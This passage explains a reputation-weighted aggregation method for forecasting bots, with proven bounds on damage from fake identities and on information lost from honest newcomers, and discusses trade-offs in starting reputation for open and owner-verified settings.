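**e^r / (1 + e^r)**

A contributor's influence is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far its report can move the forecast. Once the outcome is known, the contributor's gain is how much its report improved the forecast's log loss, scaled to stay between -1 and 1 per question. The system divides this gain by the contributor's influence to estimate what it would have earned with full influence, then adds at most about an eighth of the result to r.

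A forecaster gains no reputation by repeating what earlier contributors have put into the forecast. If the forecast starts at the market price, a forecaster that copies that price never gains reputation, and a second copy of a bot gains little once the first has reported. The order of reports therefore matters, and an operator would probably want to vary it so that the same honest bot isn't always first.

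Kutty and Sami prove two limits. The total damage from one dishonest identity, net of any good it did, is at most 8 ln(1 + e^r), where r is its starting reputation. The information lost by restricting an honest contributor is at most 66 + 21.3 ln(1 + e^(−r)). (These figures use the largest step size that the proofs allow.)

| Starting reputation | Starting influence | Most damage from 1,000 fake identities | Most information lost from one honest newcomer |
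|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5,545 | 81 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 54 | 173 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 0.4 | 279 |

Lowering the starting reputation reduces the possible damage exponentially but raises the limit on lost information only linearly. This makes the method attractive where anyone can easily create new identities. The limits on lost information are loose, but an honest newcomer does gain influence slowly. If its gain at full influence would average 0.05 per question, its reputation rises by roughly 0.006 per question. A newcomer starting at −5 then needs about 800 questions to reach an influence of one half, and one starting at −10 needs about 1,600. Metaculus asked about 300 questions in its spring tournament, so most AI models would be obsolete before they gained much influence.

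The guarantee also limits only the total damage across questions, so an attacker can build a reputation with honest forecasts on a hundred unimportant questions and use it to distort the one that matters. Capping each contributor's influence on important questions would limit this, but would lose some further information from good forecasters. Re-endowing each forecaster after every question would also weaken the guarantee, because every fake identity would get a fresh allowance each time.

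An operator who knows each bot's owner can set much higher starting reputations. If there are ten known owners and each is allowed one identity with a starting reputation of 0, total damage is limited to 55 instead of 5,545, and honest newcomers have half their full influence from the first question.
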